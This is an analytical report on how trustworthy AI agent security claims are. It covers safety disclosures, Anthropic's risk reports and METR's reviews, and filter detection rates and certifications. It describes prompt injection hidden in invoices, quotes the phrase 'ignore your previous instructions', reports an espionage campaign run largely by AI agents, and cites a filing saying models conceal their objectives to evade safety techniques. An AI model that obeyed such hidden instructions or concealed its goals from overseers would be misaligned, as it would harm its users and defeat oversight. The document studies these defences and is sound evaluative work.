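Repeating a survey can also reveal a trend, even if the level is wrong. IBM (2025) found that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of AI models or applications, and a year later the figure was more than 20%. If the same kinds of company replied both times and understood the question in the same way, much of the bias would cancel out. The rise might still reflect wider use of AI or better detection of attacks rather than weaker protection. VentureBeat surveyed 107 companies in June 2026 and rightly drew no conclusions about trends from a single month.

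Comparisons between respondents in one survey are useful for a similar reason. IBM found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure alone is weak evidence that the controls help, because most companies may lack them. But 40% of all the organisations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, at most 8% of those with an AI-related breach had such controls, which is some evidence that they help. The evidence would be stronger if companies had described their controls before the breach, because they are unlikely to call a control "proper" after an attacker has got past it.

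Surveys are also a fair way to find out what buyers worry about. When Okta commissioned a survey of 150 decision-makers, 69% said that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents, and they are the best authority on their own concerns. Their answers don't establish whether those concerns match the danger, but sponsors could get closer to finding out with little extra effort. Gravitee, for example, could have asked about experienced and suspected incidents separately, and then asked each executive to describe the most serious one.

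## What agent developers report and leave out

An agent's developer usually knows more about the agent's failings than any executive who answers a survey, because it has tested the agent and hears about flaws from customers and researchers. The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is probably the most thorough public record of how much of this knowledge developers share.

### What the AI Agent Index counted

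The team began with 95 candidate products and kept 30 that anyone could use, that handled general tasks, and that had either a large following or a prominent developer. For each agent they tried to fill in 45 fields, from its price to how a user can stop it, for a total of 1,350 entries. They relied on public material from up to the end of 2025, such as documentation, published papers and demonstration videos, and ran no tests of their own. A second annotator checked every entry.

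The companies received their draft entries on 12 December 2025 and had four weeks to correct them. About 23% replied in some form, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The four weeks included Christmas and New Year, so some companies may not have replied only because nobody read the email. Still, a company with a good test result had an easy chance to point it out.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, containment, the risks the developer assessed, the results of its own safety tests, tests by outsiders, benchmark scores, arrangements for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries mentioned earlier, which cover 30 agents, 135 (56%) were empty. In the rest of the Index, only 92 of 1,110 entries (8%) were empty. Developers readily explain what an agent does and which model it runs on, but most of the empty entries concern safety.

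The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and the team found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, which measure skills such as writing code or operating a browser. Only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes system cards as formal safety documents that cover everything from an agent's autonomy to real-world risks.

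Developers of most of the other chat agents rely on documents about the underlying model. These leave out a lot, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A company can't learn from a language model's system card whether the accounts agent built on it will ask before deleting mail.

Developers left 66% of the safety entries empty for workflow agents sold to companies, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The accounts agent would probably belong to the first group. Among browser agents, Perplexity's Comet had the highest level of autonomy in the Index, but Perplexity disclosed very little about its safety. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing specific to Comet, although Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection.

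### Claude Code and HubSpot Breeze

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents around their customer records, is more typical of business products.

| | Claude Code | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | Read-only by default; asks before editing files or running commands | Tool permissions and user roles; approval by default, though automatically triggered agents can run without it |
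| Containment | Writes only to its starting folder and subfolders; optional sandbox for commands | Acts mainly on the customer's internal databases and tools |
| Outside testing | An outside benchmark of attacks on tool use, reported in a model's system card | A penetration test by PacketLabs, with no method or results |
| Compliance | SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, HIPAA and others | SOC 2, GDPR, HIPAA and others |
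| Known incidents | An espionage campaign that used the agent | None listed |

In a penetration test, hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. HubSpot's customers can learn that PacketLabs carried one out, but without the results they don't know whether the testers broke into the system. The compliance entries mostly cover how a company handles data, and give customers little information about whether an agent will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

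According to Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, PacketLabs' test confirmed that HubSpot hadn't fully fixed prompt injection. Adversa AI is a security company with its own reasons to publicise such a finding, and its statement conflicts with the Index, in which Staufer and colleagues report no published results. A company thinking of buying Breeze could settle the question by asking HubSpot for the test report.

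Claude Code's perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds. Several of its entries cite the same document, the Opus 4.5 system card, although annotators were told to avoid counting evaluations of a model alone. The incident field lists the espionage campaign, so a serious misuse of the product counted toward the score. A developer with no incidents would have found that field harder to fill, because outsiders can rarely confirm that nothing has happened.

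The Index isn't quite consistent about outside testing either. It names three products with documented third-party tests, and Claude Code isn't among them, even though its entry includes an outside benchmark. But the Index also counts 23 agents without any such information, which leaves seven rather than three, so the team may have applied a stricter standard when naming products than when counting them. None of this changes the general picture much, but a buyer shouldn't treat a score out of eight as a safety rating. Staufer and colleagues don't present it as one, and they say that printing Claude Code's entry in full was not an endorsement.

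### Is this safety-washing?

Staufer and colleagues think the pattern suggests a "weaker form" of safety-washing, in which companies publish general frameworks and principles but disclose evidence selectively. Fifteen of the 30 agents refer to a safety framework, and all but five have at least one documented compliance standard, yet only five disclose internal safety results. A framework makes a developer look careful, but without those results readers have no way to check whether the agent meets it.

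Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of the nine agents with capability benchmarks often disclose no safety evaluations for them. These developers know how to measure an agent and publish the score, and have evidently decided that doing so is worthwhile when the score helps sales. It seems unlikely that none of them ran any safety tests, which makes the charge of selective reporting more convincing.

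But an agent with little public safety documentation may still be safe. The Index covers only public information, and a company that sells to other businesses may show its test reports to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Some developers may withhold results because details of a failed defence would help attackers. The Index found no safety framework for most Chinese developers. It drew on documents in Mandarin as well as English, but acknowledges that these developers may have compliance work that isn't publicly documented. An agent can also be fairly safe because of what it can't do. Breeze focuses on internal databases, which limits the harm it can cause outside the company, whether or not HubSpot documents this.

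As with the vendors' untested filters, a missing safety result is only weak evidence of a bad one. A better test would be to attack all 30 agents in the same way and see whether those with empty entries do worse. If they do about as well as the others, the gaps are little more than a nuisance for buyers. Until someone runs that test, the Index is best used as a list of questions to ask sellers, since a developer that can't produce a safety result when a paying customer asks for one probably doesn't have a good one.

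### Developers who publicise their own dangers

The fullest safety reporting in the Index came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Some large developers also publish alarming news about their own products. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign, with AI agents doing most of the work and people stepping in occasionally. This is the incident listed in the Index's entry for Claude Code.

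Security professionals were divided about Anthropic's report. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* describes some who treated such reports as a chance to learn and others who dismissed them as marketing. Forrester mostly sided with the first group. It argued that only the companies running the models can see how attackers use them, so without these reports nobody else would have evidence of early attempts at autonomous attacks. It also thought critics were wrong to expect the report to meet the standards of the best security companies, since Anthropic isn't one.

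That reply is only partly satisfying. If only Anthropic can see the activity, only Anthropic can confirm its account, so outsiders need more supporting detail than they would from an ordinary security report. A company checking whether the same attackers have been in its network needs indicators of compromise, even when the report comes from an AI developer.

There is a good case for reading such reports as candid, because publishing them risks losing business. Anthropic told potential customers that spies had found its agent useful, which could easily have put some of them off. Security companies have mostly done the opposite. Forrester says they reveal their own breaches only when forced to, and that it seems to take government action before a vendor admits to another flaw. Compared with companies in that older market, a developer that volunteers an account of how criminals misused its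 product is unusually open.

The report can also be read as an advertisement for the product. An agent that can carry out most of an espionage campaign can presumably handle routine business tasks such as invoicing, so the claim about the threat is also a claim about capability. Forrester observes that these reports are designed to show that the developer detected the activity, stopped it and added guardrails. "It is marketing, and we can't forget that," Forrester writes, though it still thinks the developers deserve some credit. It also advises security managers to use the reports as "ammo" when they ask for a bigger budget, so vendors of security controls stand to benefit too.

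Both readings can be true of the same report, and a self-interested report can be accurate. To learn about the developer's motives, a reader has to look for disclosures that a candid company would make and an advertiser would avoid. Suppose a reader thinks at first that the two are equally likely. Either kind of company would gladly publish an attack that makes its model look powerful, so reading about one tells the reader nothing. An embarrassing lapse in the company's own controls is more informative. If a candid company would disclose it 60% of the time and an advertiser 10% of the time, the probability that the company is candid rises from 50% to about 86%:

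(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

The percentages are invented, but Anthropic has made at least one disclosure of this type. It uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, the filters failed to cover those chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. It is hard to see how disclosing this would help sell anything. The disclosure was also easy to miss because, as The Next Web notes, most coverage led with Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low.

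The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that the risk reports would be worth much, but changed position after reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose, on the assumption that it is "not silently omitting the worst of it". That assumption matters because candour has become a selling point, as Forrester says, and a company that understands this might admit to a few lapses and hide a worse one.

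The espionage report in particular would be more credible if victims confirmed that the attack took place, or if another company found the same indicators in its own records. A developer's reports over several years would also be useful evidence. Some attackers presumably get past its defences for a long time, so if it reported only attacks it had caught promptly, it would seem to be choosing which cases to publish. An account of the agent's blunders during an attack would be more credible than one in which it performs brilliantly, because blunders don't help the developer sell subscriptions.

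### What outside reviewers added

Outside reviewers with access to non-public material have also examined Anthropic's risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests.

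The dispute over the next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version said AI was making it significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

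The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would imagine a number well below 2. That number also matters in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. The reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The August report therefore understated how close Anthropic was to its own threshold, and may have placed the company on the wrong side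 of it.

Anthropic also writes the policy that sets the threshold, and the August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February. Anyone comparing the two reports has to check whether the threshold changed as well as the result.

METR published a longer investigation at the same time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't have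 been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

A company's internal surveys need outside interpretation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that this doesn't measure how quickly the models improve, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but a press release could have used the same honest answers to claim a twelvefold speed-up.

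The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and added that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a company that has found a way to speed up its research would want to keep it from competitors. But the same explanation could be used to hide embarrassing material, and readers can't tell whether that happened. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement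 "much more than would be ideal".

The terms of a review affect how much weight its verdict deserves. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's earlier review of that section of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows, so a favourable one is weaker evidence. The reviewers also worked from the company's internal report alone. For the later investigation, METR saw far more and had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

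### Warnings to investors

Anthropic's S-1, the form a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. It contains a different kind of safety statement from a sales page, which is meant to reassure customers. Investors may later sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a filing, while an extra warning does the company little harm. A filing therefore at least partly replaces the incentive to play down danger with an incentive to mention every risk.

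*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the 69,800-word risk section in Anthropic's filing with those of Meta, at 15,600 words, and Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker, at 50,400. The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum's is also long and the company isn't known for warning that its products might cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's S-1 filing discloses risks that a buyer is unlikely to find in a product brochure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so misaligned models could undermine that work. It said the models had become better at getting around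 some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

In the experiments on credence goods, making sellers liable for bad outcomes was the most effective remedy. But Anthropic warned in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, liability could still make developers careful about leaked correspondence and deleted databases, but nobody could count on it to pay for the largest losses.

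Such warnings rarely include probabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, which is a far stronger commitment than "could pose". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. Nolan considers the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to sell shares. The two judgements are compatible, since the filing contains extraordinary sentences surrounded by a lot of routine text.

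Investors also face different risks from everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that railway manias produced the prospectus and that AI now needs a second one, for the public. An incident in which the accounts agent costs its owner $1 million could ruin a small company, but it would make no visible difference to a developer that, by Mowshowitz's count, has $131 billion on hand. A filing can therefore cover everything that matters to investors and still omit nearly everything a customer wants to know about ordinary failures.

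Anthropic treats faster research as a danger in its risk report but as an attraction in its filing. Mowshowitz describes using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. Cotra reports that by early November the company said in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed that threshold. The filing came closer to that view than the August report had, perhaps because the research had sped up in the meantime, or because lawyers would rather warn investors too early than too late.

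## How tests and certificates are made to support product claims

Customers choosing a filter for an AI agent are more likely to look at the seller's website than at a stock market filing. The website may give a detection rate or display a compliance badge. These are often based on real testing or auditing, but a test covers only certain attacks at a certain setting, and many certificates apply to the company that makes the product rather than to the product.

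### What "blocks 99% of attacks" leaves out

A vendor might advertise that its filter for the accounts mailbox "blocks 99% of attacks". That figure depends on which attacks were in the test. If most of them contained a familiar phrase such as "ignore your previous instructions", the filter could score 99% and still miss an invoice containing a polite request for a copy of last month's correspondence. If the vendor's engineers used the same attacks while building the filter, the score mostly shows that they fixed failures they had already seen.

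A small test can also produce a perfect score by luck. A filter that really stops 90% of attacks has a 12% chance of stopping all 20 in a test (0.9²⁰). A vendor that runs five such tests with different attacks has a 48% chance of at least one perfect result, and can leave the others unpublished. Most published tests, including academic ones, use a fixed list of attacks, and defences often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

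"Blocks" may be the wrong word too. Check Point's *Policies*, part of the documentation for the company's agent filter, describes a mode in which the filter detects and records suspected attacks but doesn't block them. This is a sensible way to try out a filter before it starts interfering with work.

A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. A filter that rejects every email blocks 100% of attacks. Most filters score each item and flag those above a threshold, so a vendor can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. A buyer therefore needs both rates measured at the same threshold.

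### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a month, and 100 of them are hostile. A filter with 99% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 99 of the hostile actions and misses one. It also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999 false alarms

The company gets about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 (just under 1%) are real. At two minutes each, checking them would take an employee about 337 hours, or more than eight working weeks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

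The filter looks much better in a test because attacks make up a far larger share of the messages than they do in ordinary work. In a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, the same filter would raise 990 real alarms and 10 false ones. The share of attacks is called the base rate, and a buyer has to supply it because the vendor's test can't measure it.

The share of a filter's alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are among the items it checks. In July 2026, NeuralTrust published test results for its own filter against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The filter caught 91.2% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless items, and 97.8% of its alarms were real. But half of the 21,600 test items were jailbreaks. If only 100 in a million items were attacks, the same rates would produce 91 real alarms and about 21,000 false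 ones, so only 0.4% of alarms would be real. NeuralTrust did publish enough detail for a customer to calculate this.

False alarms also add up over a task, because an agent may read many items before it finishes. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this effect for 15 prompt injection detectors. Liu replayed the correct steps of 97 simulated tasks without any attack, which produced 339 harmless outputs for the detectors to judge. A detector from ProtectAI flagged 30.1% of the outputs. Since one flagged output can stop a task, that detector would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

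The same detector had flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but this low false-alarm rate on prose didn't carry over to the records and confirmations that an agent reads. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to the message "Password updated." Even a 1% rate can be too high for an agent that reads many items. If it reads 50 items per task and the false alarms are independent, about 40% of its tasks will include at least one false alarm.

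### Sellers' figures and independent tests

When the security company Check Point (2025) announced that it was buying Lakera, the maker of the filter Lakera Guard, it advertised detection rates above 98% and false positives below 0.5% without naming the test or the setting. Meta gives more detail about its free filter, Prompt Guard 2. Its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* reports that the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks in English at a 1% false-positive rate, on a private collection of jailbreaks kept separate from the training data.

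Researchers have since tested both filters. Liu ran Prompt Guard 2 on three public sets of prompt injections. Two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, imitate the material an agent reads while working, and the third, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, compared Lakera Guard with 32 other systems in *BELLS-O* (2026).

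| Filter | Tester | Attacks | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Meta | Private set of jailbreaks | 97.5% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Liu | AgentDojo | 69.4% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Liu | τ-bench | 57.9% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Liu | BIPIA | 10.4% | 1% |
| Lakera Guard | Check Point | Not stated | Above 98% | Below 0.5% |
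| Lakera Guard, default setting | Waibl and colleagues | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Lakera Guard, default setting | Waibl and colleagues | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |

Meta's 97.5% may well be correct for the attacks it used. Prompt Guard 2 looks for text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, but many of the attacks in BIPIA just ask the model to do something unrelated. Meta's model card also reports a lower result on AgentDojo, where the filter prevented 81.2% of attacks with a small loss of usefulness. That figure is more useful to the company with the accounts agent, because its main worry is instructions hidden in mail from other people.

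The comparison is a bit unfair to Lakera Guard. Its default setting is the strictest of four. Check Point labels it "Paranoid" in its documentation and tells customers to adjust it to avoid a high false-positive rate. The default policy also turns on checks for personal data and unknown links, so if Waibl and colleagues used it, some of the alarms may have been unrelated to prompt injection. In the jailbreak test, they counted a harmless request as harmless even if it was worded as a jailbreak, though a customer might want to block such requests.

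Still, customers start with the default setting, which flagged one in seven harmless items in the injection test. At that rate, a million actions containing 100 attacks would produce about 144,000 false alarms. A more lenient setting would reduce false alarms but would probably miss more attacks. Check Point could settle the question by publishing the test, along with the false-alarm and missed-attack rates at each of the four settings.

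After the press release came out, CyberScoop reported Lakera as "claiming" the numbers in it. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* says the product "has been shown to deliver" the same numbers, but doesn't say who showed this.

The choice of attacks can also mislead an independent tester. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections at a 1% false-alarm rate but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's test weren't among them, but they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai had concluded in 2025, based on BIPIA, that PIGuard was effective against this type of attack. Waibl and colleagues tested PIGuard on two other collections and also rated it highly, with 92.1% detection and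 0.3% false alarms.

NeuralTrust discloses that it tested its filter for hidden instructions on held-out parts of the filter's own training data, so the PIGuard result is a reason to discount the filter's score. Waibl and colleagues nearly made a related mistake. They used a Mistral model to write some of their test prompts, and a small Mistral model then scored highest by a wide margin, at about 97%. After they had another company's model reword the prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

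Results also vary with the harmless material in a test. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the filter LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate when the harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking wording. The language the prompts are written in may also matter. In *Inside AI Guardrails*, Sendín (2026) tested several filters on 80,000 Dutch prompts, and the best, from Cisco, had an F1 score of 0.845. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, so if the two shares were equal, the filter missed about 15% of the attacks.

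Some filters did well in Liu's tests. A detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms. Liu found no overlap between the detector's training data and the tests. But the detector caught only 37.7% of the attacks in BIPIA, so Liu recommends using even good detectors alongside safeguards that don't depend on recognising an attack. A company can measure false alarms itself, without any attacks, by running a month of its agent's ordinary mail through a filter.

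### Who may publish a bad result

Software companies have long tried to control comparisons of their products. In 1983 the computer scientist David DeWitt published a benchmark in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a licence clause forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without permission, and other companies copied it. Network Associates, which owned McAfee's antivirus software, went further and prohibited unapproved reviews. It invoked this rule after the magazine Network World criticised its firewall in 1999. New York's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the rule.

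In February 2017, the testing firm NSS Labs was about to publish a comparison of products that protect computers from attack. CrowdStrike, which made one of the products, had paid NSS for private tests, disliked how NSS ran them and refused to take part in the public one. NSS tested CrowdStrike's product anyway. CrowdStrike sued, accusing NSS of getting the software through a reseller in breach of its terms, and asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication. The judge refused, and NSS published a poor rating for CrowdStrike at that year's RSA conference.

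When NSS and CrowdStrike settled in May 2019, NSS withdrew the result. It acknowledged that the test was incomplete, that it hadn't properly configured CrowdStrike's product with its prevention features on, and that the results were inaccurate. The dispute is therefore not a clear case of a vendor suppressing bad news, but the settlement isn't a neutral finding either, since NSS had a reason to end the lawsuit. Either way, anyone who chose a product based on the 2017 rating waited more than two years for the correction.

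In May 2018 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include both security companies and testers, adopted a standard for such tests. Testers who follow it announce their plans in advance, tell vendors they will be included and let them comment on the results. Advance notice might have exposed the wrong settings in the CrowdStrike test. But it also gives vendors time to tune a product for the test, and vendors have a lot of influence in the organisation that wrote the rules.

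In September 2018 NSS sued the organisation, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who didn't follow the standard. It dropped the case in 2019, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott. NSS closed in October 2020.

Testers of agent controls have the same difficulty with access. Liu's comparison covers only detectors whose developers publish them or grant access on request, and one developer didn't grant it. It leaves out closed commercial products, which most companies would be paying for. Waibl and colleagues included some, but had to rely on the settings the sellers provided. Sellers could make such tests easier by stating which configuration they consider fair and letting anyone publish its scores.

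### A ranking built from documents

Adversa AI, the company that reported on HubSpot's Breeze agent, also publishes a ranking, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026). It scores 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage could follow and how strong their defences are, and places only 11 in the group that is both capable and well defended. SecurityWeek welcomed the project in *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* and called the products "the 100 agents tested".

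Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes how a series of AI systems gathered public documents about each agent, scored them and checked one another's scores. People reviewed the results that the systems flagged, then approved the final list. Adversa didn't attack any of the agents for the ranking, so it resembles the AI Agent Index more than a laboratory test. Unlike the Index, it turns the documents into a score. Adversa acknowledges that a closed product with excellent but undocumented controls gets little credit.

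The formula for the score is

B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

where A is the agent's exposure to attack, B is the damage that a compromised agent could do, and D is the strength of its defences. When D is 7, the score is simply B. Suppose two accounts agents both have an A of 5 and a D of 7. One can only draft replies and has a B of 2.5, while the other can also make payments and run programs, and has a B of 8. The first scores 2.5 and the second scores 8.

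A higher score is better. Under Adversa's recommended labels, the second agent would be "Minimal Risk" and the first "Critical Risk", although the two are equally well defended and the second could do far more damage. Adversa intends the score to reward useful capabilities that come with adequate defences, which is reasonable to measure. But a buyer who reads the label as a measure of danger would choose the wrong agent. Neelou and colleagues themselves advise buyers to value a small potential for damage as much as a long list of controls.

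The publicity also overstated the findings. Adversa AI claims in the *AIRQ* (2026) press release that 98% of agents "ship critically vulnerable". That figure is the share of agents that can read private data, receive text from outsiders and send information out. The accounts agent has all three abilities because its job requires them, and whether anyone can exploit them depends on its controls. Adversa also claims in the press release that nobody can independently verify 83% of vendors' security claims. In the report, 83% is the share of the defence points Adversa awarded that had no public evidence behind them, rather than a share of vendors' claims.

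Adversa calls the rating independent, but it sells simulated attacks on agents and software that protects them, and the report advises buyers to demand the results of simulated attacks. Its listed contributors include people from Cisco and CrowdStrike, which also sell agent controls. Security companies have used "independent" loosely before. The weapons-scanner company Evolv, for example, used it for a test report that it had helped to edit. Adversa deserves credit for publishing its formula and its rules for evidence, because nobody could have noticed the problem with the labels without them.

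### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

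For the accounts agent, the auditor might check that the developer cancels former employees' logins and reviews changes to the agent's software. These checks are useful because a thief with an old login could read the customer's mail. But the report could be accurate and the agent could still obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and audits itself. An outside certifier can confirm that the developer has a procedure for testing agents and follows it. The standard sets no minimum share of prompt injections that an agent must resist, so a developer could follow its procedure, get a poor result, record a decision to accept the risk and keep its certificate.

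Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and four of the five kinds of defence they scored in its agent. The score for the fifth, monitoring, counts certificates as evidence. The finding is consistent with what the certificates cover, but it is weak evidence because the defence scores are based on documents rather than tests. Most agents in the AI Agent Index have at least one documented compliance standard, so a certificate does little to distinguish one seller from another.

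### The seal that attracted the wrong sites

Certified products can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices for a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites.

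Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, the process that drives good cars out of the market in Akerlof's model. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains much more and can get one just as easily if the certifier barely checks applicants.

Suppose 10% of 900 trustworthy sites and 30% of 100 untrustworthy sites apply for a seal. If the certifier accepts every applicant, 30 of the 120 certified sites (25%) are untrustworthy, compared with 70 of the 880 others (8%), so a customer would be safer choosing a site without the seal. If the certifier instead rejects 90% of the untrustworthy applicants, only 3 of the 93 certified sites (3%) are untrustworthy, compared with 97 of the 907 others (11%).

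When the applicants are the same, a seal's value depends on how many bad ones the certifier rejects. Edelman's comparison of TRUSTe with a competing seal, BBBOnline, supports this. BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and the sites it certified were slightly more trustworthy than others. A certifier funded by fees loses money whenever it rejects an applicant. The Federal Trade Commission later brought a case against TRUSTe over checks it had failed to carry out.

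Edelman's result is a correlation from one market, and it doesn't mean certified agents are more dangerous than uncertified ones. Large business customers often require SOC 2, so careful developers also have a strong reason to get it, which weakens the selection effect.

### AIUC-1 and the new outside auditors

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote AIUC-1, a newer standard, specifically for agents. Adversa says it has more than 50 controls, with adversarial testing every quarter, and names Schellman as the auditor. Testers who attack the agent itself could find out whether it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, so AIUC-1 is more relevant to that risk than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001.

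Whether the certificate avoids TRUSTe's problem depends on how hard the audit is to pass. Suppose a certificate brings in $200,000 of extra sales. A careful developer spends $100,000 on the audit and a few repairs, while a careless one would need to spend $300,000 because its agent fails so many tests. Only the careful developer would gain from getting certified, unless the careless one made the repairs for other reasons, which would make customers safer anyway. But if both could pass for $20,000, both would buy the certificate.

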